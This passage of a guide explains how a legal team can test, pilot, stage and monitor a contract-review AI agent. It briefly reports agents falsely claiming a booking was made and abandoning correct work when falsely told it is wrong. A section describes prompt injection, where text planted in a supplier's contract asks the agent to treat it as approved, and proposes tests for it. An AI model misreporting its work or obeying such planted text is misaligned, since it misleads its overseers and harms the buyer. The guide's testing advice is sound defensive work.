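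To test for conflicts across documents, the team can put a 12-month cap in the main agreement and a 24-month cap in the order form, with no clause establishing which document prevails. A subtler test uses a question whose answer depends on a definition. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when given the definition.

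Many products search the contract for relevant passages and give the model only those, so the agent may not see the definition. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments, the passages included the relevant definition only 29–44% of the time. The reporting clause looks complete on its own, so nothing in it indicates that a definition is missing.

### Questions the playbook doesn't answer

A good test case from the running example is the 36-month cap under a playbook that only goes up to 24 months. The team can find others in its email, in threads where a colleague asked how to handle a contract issue and had to wait for an answer.

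*AppSci-Bench* (2026) shows one way to set up such cases. It pairs each of 50 commercial contracts with one of four company policies, such as a risk-averse one or one that protects intellectual property. The system reports which clauses break the policy, quotes its evidence, and separately lists clauses it finds too ambiguous to rule on. The separate list is worth copying because it lets the agent flag uncertainty and the team count how often it does so.

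A legal team can use the same contracts to test the agent's explanations by changing one input at a time. For example, the team can lower the playbook's limit and check that the verdict changes.

### Changes to refuse, and text addressed to the agent

RedlineBench found that agents accept changes far too readily, so the test needs supplier edits that the buyer should reject. In a second round, the supplier should insist on those edits without giving a new reason, or claim that the buyer's correct edit was a mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* reports that agents damage correct work when falsely told it is wrong. The team should also include a similar case where the supplier's complaint is justified, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everything.

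A supplier's document can also contain text meant for the agent instead of the buyer's lawyers, such as a request to treat the contract as already approved. This text may be in a comment, in the file's properties, or somewhere else a person wouldn't notice it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the contract as text, so it may follow an instruction that came from the contract. A guide to agent pilots published on Mondaq recommends testing for prompt injection before an agent gets access to sensitive systems.

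The team can copy ten of its cases, add such text to the copies, and compare the agent's verdicts with those on the originals. The agent should reach the same verdict and tell a lawyer about the added text. The team should run these tests in a closed environment with a dummy mailbox and no access to the signature system. Ten passes don't show that the agent would resist someone who had studied it, so the team still needs ordinary software to block actions outside the agent's authority.

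### Why planted errors aren't enough

An agent can learn to spot the kinds of problem that people plant in contracts and still miss problems an experienced lawyer would raise. The evidence comes from a Japanese study, *XLaw-JP-27B*. Shin (2026) planted 26 kinds of one-sided problem, including uncapped liability for one party, in sound clauses from government model contracts, then trained a small language model on reviews of those clauses.

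Shin tested the model on 93 other clauses, using checklists based on the official commentary, which was written by a committee supervised by lawyers. The trained model covered 24.2% of the checklist points, and the original covered 24.0%. A second round with 34 kinds of problem didn't help either. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5%, though it also graded the answers and may have favoured its own.

One of the clauses came from a trademark licence. According to the commentary, it was meant to prevent misuse by the licensee, because under Japanese law such misuse lets anyone apply to cancel the trademark's registration. The small model wrote a fluent review that missed this risk. Instead, it raised the lack of royalties and an unclear duration, which could apply to almost any licence.

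This experiment suggests that finding planted errors and finding real ones are different enough skills for a team to test both. It was a training experiment with a small model, so it doesn't show that an agent with a high score on planted errors will do badly on real ones. To test both, the example includes 20 naturally occurring problems among its 60 problem cases. Good sources of these are disputes, amendments that corrected an earlier mistake, and advice from outside lawyers.

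Graders should also look for mistakes that nobody anticipated. *Parthenon Law* (2026) sorted the errors in 1,251 runs of an agent using GPT-5.5 on legal tasks. Missing facts and names were the most common, followed by errors in numbers and dates, and both were more common than misuse of legal rules. An agent can make these errors even when it redlines a sound contract.

### Run each case several times

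*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises published agent scores for too often relying on a single run. Scores can vary widely between runs. When Shin ran the same system four times on one 175-point bar exam paper, the scores differed by 10 to 16 points.

An agent's average accuracy alone doesn't show how consistent it is. If an agent has a 90% chance of being right on each run and its runs are independent, it will get only about 59% of cases right on all five runs (0.9^5), or about 35 of the 60 problem cases. Another agent could also average 90% by getting 54 cases right every time and the same six wrong every time.

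Real agents' repeated runs on a task fall between perfectly consistent and independent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of single runs and on all 20 runs for 46.9% of tasks. If the runs had been independent, each with a 58.3% chance of success, it would have succeeded on all 20 for about 0.002% of tasks. Kimi K3 was far less consistent, succeeding at least once on 93.9% of tasks but every time on only 17.6%. On Zhang and colleagues' contract questions, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 84.7% but was right every time on only 75% of the contracts.

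The team can follow *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) and sort its cases into those the agent always, sometimes and never gets right. It should start with the cases the agent never gets right. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken, so the lawyers should first recheck the answer they marked as correct. If that answer is right, they have found a type of clause the agent can't handle. In the cases the agent sometimes gets right, disagreement between runs could alert a lawyer to an error.

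A team still needs the answer key if it runs the agent several times on each question, because the agent can repeat the same error. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 invented questions, then asked each one ten more times. The model repeated 41% of its original errors in all ten answers, and taking the majority answer would have left 62% of the errors in place.

### How many cases are enough?

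If the agent catches 57 of the 60 problems, its catch rate is 95%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 98%, so the agent could be missing as many as one problem in seven.

A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance of missing nothing in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, which is roughly 3 ÷ n when p is small.

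| Cases without a miss | Miss rate the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 798 | 0.375% |

The last row is the error rate above which a lawyer's review was worthwhile in the earlier example of a $20,000 loss.

These figures assume that each case provides separate evidence. Running the same 60 cases five times shows how consistent the agent is on those contracts, not how it would do on others, so the runs still count as 60 cases rather than 300. Sixty problems in six contracts also provide much less evidence than sixty problems in sixty contracts, because an agent that misreads one supplier's layout may miss every problem in that contract. NIST's report AI 800-3 offers statistical models for estimating accuracy beyond the items in a test. A legal team can manage without these models if it counts contracts instead of runs and uses contracts from many suppliers.

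Results for each kind of problem are even less certain. An agent that catches all eight missing clauses in the test could still miss up to 31% of missing clauses in general. If the general counsel worries most about missing clauses, the team should test the agent on 60 of them and include fewer problems of another kind.

### Grade blind, against lawyers' normal work

The team should compare the agent with the company's lawyers working under ordinary conditions. Lawyers who didn't write the answer key review the same files with the usual deadline and interruptions. Someone then copies their work and the agent's into the same template, removes the names and shuffles the order. Graders who don't know which is which mark each one against the key. Graders may still sometimes guess which work is the agent's, because agents tend to make longer edits than lawyers, so the most important marks should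 depend on facts such as whether the final redline removes clause 11.4.

Graders should check what the agent did rather than rely on its summary. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when no reservation exists. In a contract test, the evidence is the redline file and the dummy mailbox.

The team should compare the agent's results with the lawyers' problem by problem. Suppose the contracts contain 60 problems, of which the agent catches 57 and the lawyers catch 54. If both catch 52 of them, the agent alone catches five, the lawyers alone catch two, and both miss one. They differ on only seven problems, and two equally good reviewers would split those seven at least this unevenly about 45% of the time, so the team couldn't conclude that the agent is better.

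Five runs of 120 cases produce 600 outputs to grade. Software can compare most verdicts with the answer key, and an AI judge can sort the written explanations. NAAIMES advises checking any automated grader against human judgement on a representative sample. Lawyers should also read every output the software fails on a critical term, and some that it passes. At least one lawyer should time how long it takes to check and correct the agent's redlines, because even a fast agent saves no time if checking its work takes as long as reviewing the contract.

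### What can a small team do with 30 contracts?

At half an hour per case, two lawyers would each spend 60 hours writing the answers for 120 cases. A team of three can't spare that much time. Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are a great start, but its advice is for developers improving an early product, where each change has a large effect. A test on 30 contracts can show that an agent fails often, but not that it rarely fails.

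The team could choose 30 contracts that each contain one known problem and use the sound clauses in the same files to count false alarms. It could decide beforehand to reject the agent if it misses three or more problems. An agent that misses 20% of problems would fail this test 96% of the time, while one that misses 3% would fail only about 6% of the time. The second lawyer could be outside counsel and check only the ten riskiest answers.

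The team could test more kinds of defect by altering copies of the same contracts, although its evidence would still come from only 30 contracts. Even if the agent passes, a lawyer should keep reading every redline before it goes out. If she reviews the contract herself before opening the agent's version, her review also gives the team a new test case. At ten agreements a month, that would add 60 test cases in six months.

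### Putting the test into a pilot agreement

A pilot agreement lets the buyer use the agent for a limited period, on limited work, before committing to a full contract. The Mondaq guide compares a pilot to vetting a job candidate and recommends writing down the agent's job, the systems it may use and the limits on its authority. The software buyer's agreement could let the agent draft redlines for contracts worth up to $200,000 a year but not send them.

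The agreement should also say how the parties will measure success, who will measure it and what the agent's work will be compared with. If the vendor can exclude poor scans as "unsupported documents" after seeing the results, the agent's score will rise even though the agent hasn't improved. The safest rule is to count every contract the team submits and treat a crash as a failure.

The guide separates problems that the vendor may fix and retest from those that should pause or end the pilot. In the running example, the terms could be:

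- The company pauses the agent at once if it sends anything outside its authority, or if part of its log is missing.
- The company ends the pilot if the agent misses more than six of the 60 problems.
- The vendor gets one chance to fix too many needless escalations, and the team retests on new cases.

The retest has to use new cases because the vendor will have adjusted the product to the old ones. During the pilot, the company should also test the pause by stopping the agent mid-task and checking that nothing goes out afterwards.

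The guide also recommends barring the vendor from expanding the agent's access or autonomy without written approval, and requiring the vendor to report the cost of each task, including retries and human review. It advises against moving automatically from pilot to full use. If the contract renews by default, the company can end up with an agent whose results nobody has looked at. The guide cautions that contract terms mostly decide who pays for a failure and don't prevent one.

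### The acceptance table

The acceptance table lists the results the agent needs for each level of autonomy. The team fills it in before the test and can attach it to the pilot agreement. In this example, the lawyers' answer key requires escalation in 40 of the 60 problem cases.

| What the team measures | Needed if a lawyer reads every redline first | Needed if the agent sends first |
|---|---|---|
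| Critical terms: problems caught in all five runs | At least 57 of 60 | All of 300 |
| Explanations: quotations and playbook entries are correct and complete | 95% of decisions | 99% of decisions |
| Explanations: the verdict changes as the stated reason predicts when a tester changes one input | 18 of 20 pairs | 20 of 20 pairs |
| Missed escalations | At most 2 of 40 | None |
| Needless escalations | At most 12 of 60 | At most 6 of 60 |
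| Text addressed to the agent | No changed verdicts in 10 copies | No changed verdicts, and a report each time |
| Reconstruction: an outsider rebuilds the decision from the log | 9 of 10 decisions | 10 of 10 decisions |

The agent has to pass every row in a column. If the team averaged the rows, an agent could make up for missed escalations by having few needless ones, and an agent that never escalates has none.

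The team should set the numbers according to how much harm a mistake would do. In the first column, a miss rate of 5% is tolerable only because a lawyer reads the contract afterwards. If she catches 60% of the agent's misses, 2% of the problems get through. If she catches 30%, 3.5% get through, and the team may want a stricter limit. In the second column, even if the agent misses nothing in 300 cases, its true miss rate could still be 1%. That could be acceptable for notice periods, but it is too high for the liability terms in the example, so a lawyer should keep reading those.

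For the last row, the team picks ten decisions and gives the records to someone who had no part in the test, such as a lawyer from another department. She has half an hour per decision to answer the questions an auditor would ask, including which draft the agent read and who approved the result. The team then compares her answers with what happened.

The ten should include a wrong decision and a contract that someone edited after approval, because a company will need to investigate cases like these. They should also include two runs that reached the same verdict by different steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that varying sequences of actions make compliance audits harder, and a log that is easy to follow for one sequence may be confusing for another. If she has to ask the people who ran the test what an entry means, that decision counts as a failure.

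## What should extend or withdraw an agent's authority after it goes live?

An agent that passes a test on the team's own contracts should start with little authority, gain more as it builds a record on live work, and lose some when conditions change. The test measured one version of the agent, applying one version of the playbook to the kinds of contract the company signed last year, and all three soon change.

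### Why a passed test expires

The vendor may replace the model, and a newer model isn't better at everything. On LegalOn's 494 contract decisions, GPT-5.5 scored three points below GPT-5.4. That gap could be chance, but a team can't assume an upgrade helps. Even a new version with a higher overall score may miss exceptions to liability caps that the old one caught.

The company also changes its own rules. If the general counsel lowers the fallback on liability from 24 months' fees to 18, the earlier tests no longer cover the rule the agent has to apply. New types of contract can also arrive without anyone deciding to allow them, for instance when procurement starts sending equipment leases to the same inbox.

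Besides asking for more when the agent rarely refuses, suppliers may learn which parts of a contract it doesn't check. If the buyer never comments on schedules, the supplier's lawyers may start putting exceptions to the cap there. They can do this without knowing that an agent is reading, because negotiators learn the habits of human opponents in the same way.

### Giving authority in stages

The best-documented example of giving an AI system authority in stages comes from medicine. Utah has agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against a few companies whose AI systems handle prescriptions. The first agreement, with Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then only 5–10% of cases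 a month.

A later agreement, with the acne treatment company Nolla Health, sets numerical conditions for giving the system more authority. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla's system must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time. It must also miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who don't qualify for the drug and need a doctor at once.

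A contract team could borrow both conditions, but an agreement rate mixes two kinds of mistake. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives early results for Doctronic. The system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases it asked for more information or a closer check, and doctors thought 31% of those requests were too cautious. Overall agreement was therefore about 85%. The system recommended a renewal that the doctor didn't support in 6.5% of all cases, which matters far more for safety than the 8.7% in which it was too cautious. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sensibly requires separate agreement rates for accepted and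 denied requests.

A record of no missed hard stops also means little if the agent faced few cases that required escalation. A contract team should therefore set a minimum number of these cases and plant some if too few arise naturally.

For the software buyer, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move up | What moves it back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
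| Silent running | Reviews live contracts, but lawyers see its work only after finishing their own | 100 contracts with results no worse than in the test | Not applicable |
| Proposals only | Drafts redlines that a lawyer reads before they go out | 300 confidentiality agreements in a row with every critical term right, on the current version | Results clearly worse than in the test |
| Approval of one low-risk type | Approves confidentiality agreements that trigger nothing in the authority table | Each further contract type starts again at silent running | A serious wrong approval, a model change, a new playbook entry for these agreements, or a gap in the log |

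Silent running saves no time, because the lawyers still do all their usual work. But it is worth doing for a month or two, because lawyers who haven't seen the agent's answers can't be swayed by them. When a lawyer and the agent disagree, a second lawyer decides who was right and how much the mistake would have mattered. Utah's regulators get similar information about Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, Doctronic had graded its disagreements with doctors from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

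Utah's middle stage, in which a doctor checks a prescription after the system has issued it, suits contracts less well. A doctor can phone a patient and stop a drug, but a company can't cancel a signed contract just because its lawyer later objects. The buyer could instead hold at least the first 100 agreements for a day each, after the agent approves them and before they are signed.

A few legal businesses already work at the earlier stages. Superlegal, which Utah has authorised to review contracts with AI, says in its *Utah Consumer Disclosure & Regulatory Status* that people review every edit and redline. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Philip Young, founder of the English small-debt recovery firm Garfield, checked all the documents from live claims at launch and planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in them. He didn't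 say what accuracy would be enough. A UK government paper, *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab*, says the regulator agreed monitoring arrangements with Garfield and a solicitor remains fully accountable for the service.

An agent should gain authority only when the evidence supports it, whatever the original timetable. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In October, according to Origo, doctors still had to approve every refill. Withdrawal can also be partial. Utah removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list over safety concerns and let the pilot continue with the rest. A legal team can likewise withdraw an agent's authority over one type of clause and let it keep handling the others.

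Starting an agent with little authority also makes complaints easier to handle. When 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, the state refused because doctors were still reviewing every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Running an agent silently gives a contract team comparable data before a supplier sees any of the agent's work.

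### Sampling the contracts nobody read

Once an agent approves contracts on its own, someone has to read a random sample of them to find the wrong approvals. If 1% are wrong, a monthly sample of 100 will contain no wrong approvals about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and the team might conclude that the agent makes no mistakes.

The 63% figure also holds only if the lawyer notices every mistake in the sample. If she catches 60% of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to 45%. Three monthly samples combined would have a 95% chance of containing a wrong approval, but by then a faulty version could have been approving contracts for three months.

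A lawyer's sample of 100 approved contracts is more likely to include a mistake if she draws most of it from the riskier contracts. Suppose 1% of approved contracts contain a mistake, and the fifth that are on suppliers' own forms account for four-fifths of those mistakes. The error rate is then 4% in that group and 0.25% in the rest. If she takes 80 contracts from the riskier group and 20 from the rest, the chance that her sample contains a mistake is 96%, compared with 63% for a random sample. Other signs of risk include a first contract with a new supplier, a value just under the agent's limit, and edits shortly before signature.

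She has to weight the results by each group's share of all approvals. If she finds three wrong approvals among the 80 and none among the 20, the estimated error rate for all approvals is 0.2 × 3.75% + 0.8 × 0%, or 0.75%. Reporting three errors in 100 contracts as a 3% error rate would make the rate look four times as high. The 20 contracts from the safer group are too few to measure its error rate, but samples collected over several months can show whether the team has misjudged where the risk is.

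### Retests and trends

After every model change, the team should run its test cases on the new version before letting it approve anything. During the pilot, a retest needed new cases because the vendor had adjusted the product to the old ones. A general model update usually isn't tuned to the team's cases, so the team can reuse them and compare the two versions case by case. If both versions catch 57 of 60 problems but the new one misses three that the old one caught, a lawyer should review those three before accepting the update. The team should add every mistake it finds in live work to the test set, and replace some older cases each time because the vendor may have seen them.

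Vendors sometimes update an agent without notice. To detect this, the team can run ten cases each week on which the agent has always given the same verdict. If two verdicts change in a week when the vendor reported no update, the team should ask the vendor why and treat the shift as a model change until it gets an answer.

Escalation figures vary somewhat by chance. If the agent handles 200 contracts a month and escalates 20% of them, the monthly number will usually fall between about 29 and 51 even if nothing has changed. A drop to 25 is worth investigating, because people don't complain about escalations they never receive.

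The override rate also depends on how carefully the lawyer reads, so it helps to break the figures down by supplier. If the agent used to accept 60% of one supplier's changes and now accepts 85%, the supplier may have become more reasonable, or it may have learned what the agent will accept. Reading five of that supplier's recent contracts should show which.

### What the vendor's contract should guarantee

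These checks depend on information that the vendor controls. In September 2026, Solicitors Journal's *Why Agentic AI makes human judgment more important* described how a routine clause allowing the vendor to update its service can weaken a customer's records. Without any change to the contract's wording, the vendor may keep logs for a shorter time, move detailed audit functions to a more expensive subscription, or change which actions it records. An investigator may then find that the entries she needs no longer exist.

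The article suggests that the vendor promise not to materially degrade logging, that it give notice of significant changes, and that the buyer have a right to terminate if the vendor removes critical functions. A buyer of a contract agent needs a few more terms. The time periods below are starting points for negotiation.

| Subject | What the buyer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, early access to the new version for a retest, and use of the old version until the retest is finished |
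| Logging | No reduction in what the product records or how long it keeps the records, and no extra charge for them |
| Export | Complete records in a format that other software can read, during the contract and for 90 days afterwards |
| Audit and cooperation | Access to records and knowledgeable staff when the buyer investigates a mistake or has to answer a court, regulator or insurer |
| Incidents | Notice within two days of any defect that could affect the buyer's contracts, even if another customer found it |
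| Exit | A right to leave if the vendor breaks these terms, help with moving to another product, and return of the playbook and test cases |

Returning the playbook doesn't help much if the vendor has already trained a model on it. Solicitors Journal points out that a right to use customer data to "improve" a service may now cover training, and that deleting the data may not remove what the model learned. The buyer's suppliers may use the same vendor, so the contract should forbid training on the buyer's fallback positions from the start.

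New features can also come with online terms, and an administrator who accepts them may override protections the legal team negotiated. The main contract should take priority over any such terms, and the company should decide who may accept them.

Companies that hire an integrator, a firm that builds agents into a customer's systems, need similar detail in their contract with that firm. A legal update on Mondaq recommends specifying which decisions the agent may make and where human review remains.

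A large vendor may refuse some of this to a small customer. If it won't give notice of model changes, the weekly test is a partial substitute. If it won't promise to keep its logs, the company should leave the agent at the proposals stage, where a lawyer sees each decision before it takes effect.

### What insurers ask about agents

Some insurers now want to know how companies control their agents. Foley's account of the general counsel discussion, published by Legal 500, reports that insurers are asking "pointed questions" about AI controls and that some adjust prices and limits according to the answers. It doesn't list the questions. A commentary on the market, Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, suggests what insurers should ask:

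- whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system
- what stops an agent from reaching systems and data outside its role
- whether written policies state what agents must not do
- how the company finds AI tools that employees use without permission

PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that insurance cover and premiums will depend increasingly on permission controls, approval thresholds, monitoring and audit trails. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to document who governs and owns their AI before renewal, strengthen vendor contracts, and rehearse how a claim would proceed. A team that uses the stages above will already have much of this paperwork.

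Good answers don't guarantee that a policy covers a wrong approval. Cyber policies usually cover security events, such as a break-in. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that an agent can cause a loss by using access the company deliberately gave it. Approving a bad liability clause is one example.

Errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, may not help either. It generally requires someone to allege a wrongful act by the company, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* asks whether this insurance still applies when no person made an error. It also describes new exclusions for claims involving AI, including one from the insurer Berkley that applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone.

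Liability policies also commonly exclude liability that a company took on only by signing a contract. The buyer should describe a specific case to its broker, such as an agent approving uncapped liability for confidentiality breaches, and ask the broker to say in writing which policy would pay.

### What to do after a wrong approval

Suppose the agent approves confidentiality agreements without a lawyer's review, and a lawyer checking the monthly sample finds one it should not have approved. The supplier had added a sentence limiting protection to information marked "confidential", which the playbook forbids. The company's employees rarely mark anything, so most of what they have sent to that supplier may be unprotected.

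The team should first stop the agent from approving confidentiality agreements, hold any that are waiting for signature, and suspend the scheduled deletion of logs. If the cause might affect other contract types, it should stop those approvals too. Any lawyer on the team should be able to do this without permission, because an unnecessary stop causes only a few days' delay. Only the general counsel should be able to extend the agent's authority.

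Next, the team looks for the same mistake in other contracts. It has to search the signed agreements, because a problem the agent overlooked won't be in its notes. A word search for "marked" and "designated" would find most versions of the sentence, and a lawyer can read the remaining agreements if there aren't too many. If, for example, nine of 140 agreements contain the mistake and the agent approved all nine after a model update, the new version is the likely cause. If it approved some of them before the update, the playbook entry may never have been clear.

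The team should first tell the employees who share information with those nine suppliers, because they can start marking documents the same day. It also needs to tell the general counsel, the vendor and, if a policy might cover the mistake, the insurer, since policies often require prompt notice. The team will have to tell the suppliers when it asks them for an amendment. Delay could weaken the company's legal position, particularly if the contract releases the company from an agent's mistake only when the company gives prompt notice.

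Most suppliers will probably agree to a one-line amendment if the agreement protects their information too. If a supplier refuses, employees can keep marking what they send, or send less.

Once the team or vendor has corrected the cause, the team adds several wordings of the bad sentence to its fixed test set and runs the whole set again. If the agent passes, it returns only to the proposals stage. The earlier test missed this problem, so the agent should have to build a new record on live contracts before it approves them alone again.

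### When monitoring costs more than it saves

For a company with few contracts, this checking can take longer than doing the work by hand. Suppose a lawyer needs 15 minutes to review a confidentiality agreement, whether by hand or as part of the monthly sample, and that retests, trend figures and vendor notices take another three hours a month. The table leaves out escalations and the price of the agent.

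| Agreements a month | Lawyers' time without the agent | Agreements sampled | Time spent monitoring | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 hours | 10 | 5.5 hours | −0.5 hours |
| 100 | 25 hours | 50 | 15.5 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 400 | 100 hours | 100 | 28 hours | 72 hours |

The company with 20 agreements a month also gets weak protection for its effort. If 1% of approvals are wrong, a sample of ten has about a 10% chance of including a wrong one. The agent would need 15 months to reach 300 correct decisions in a row, and the vendor will probably have changed the model before then, which restarts the count.

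A company of this size should usually keep the agent at the proposals stage, where the lawyer monitors it through her ordinary reading. The agent would still save time if its redlines cut her work from 15 minutes to 10. Some companies may accept a small loss of lawyers' time so that the agent can return an agreement on a Sunday night, when a customer is waiting. They would still need the sample and the retests, and should weigh those hours against the benefit of a faster answer.
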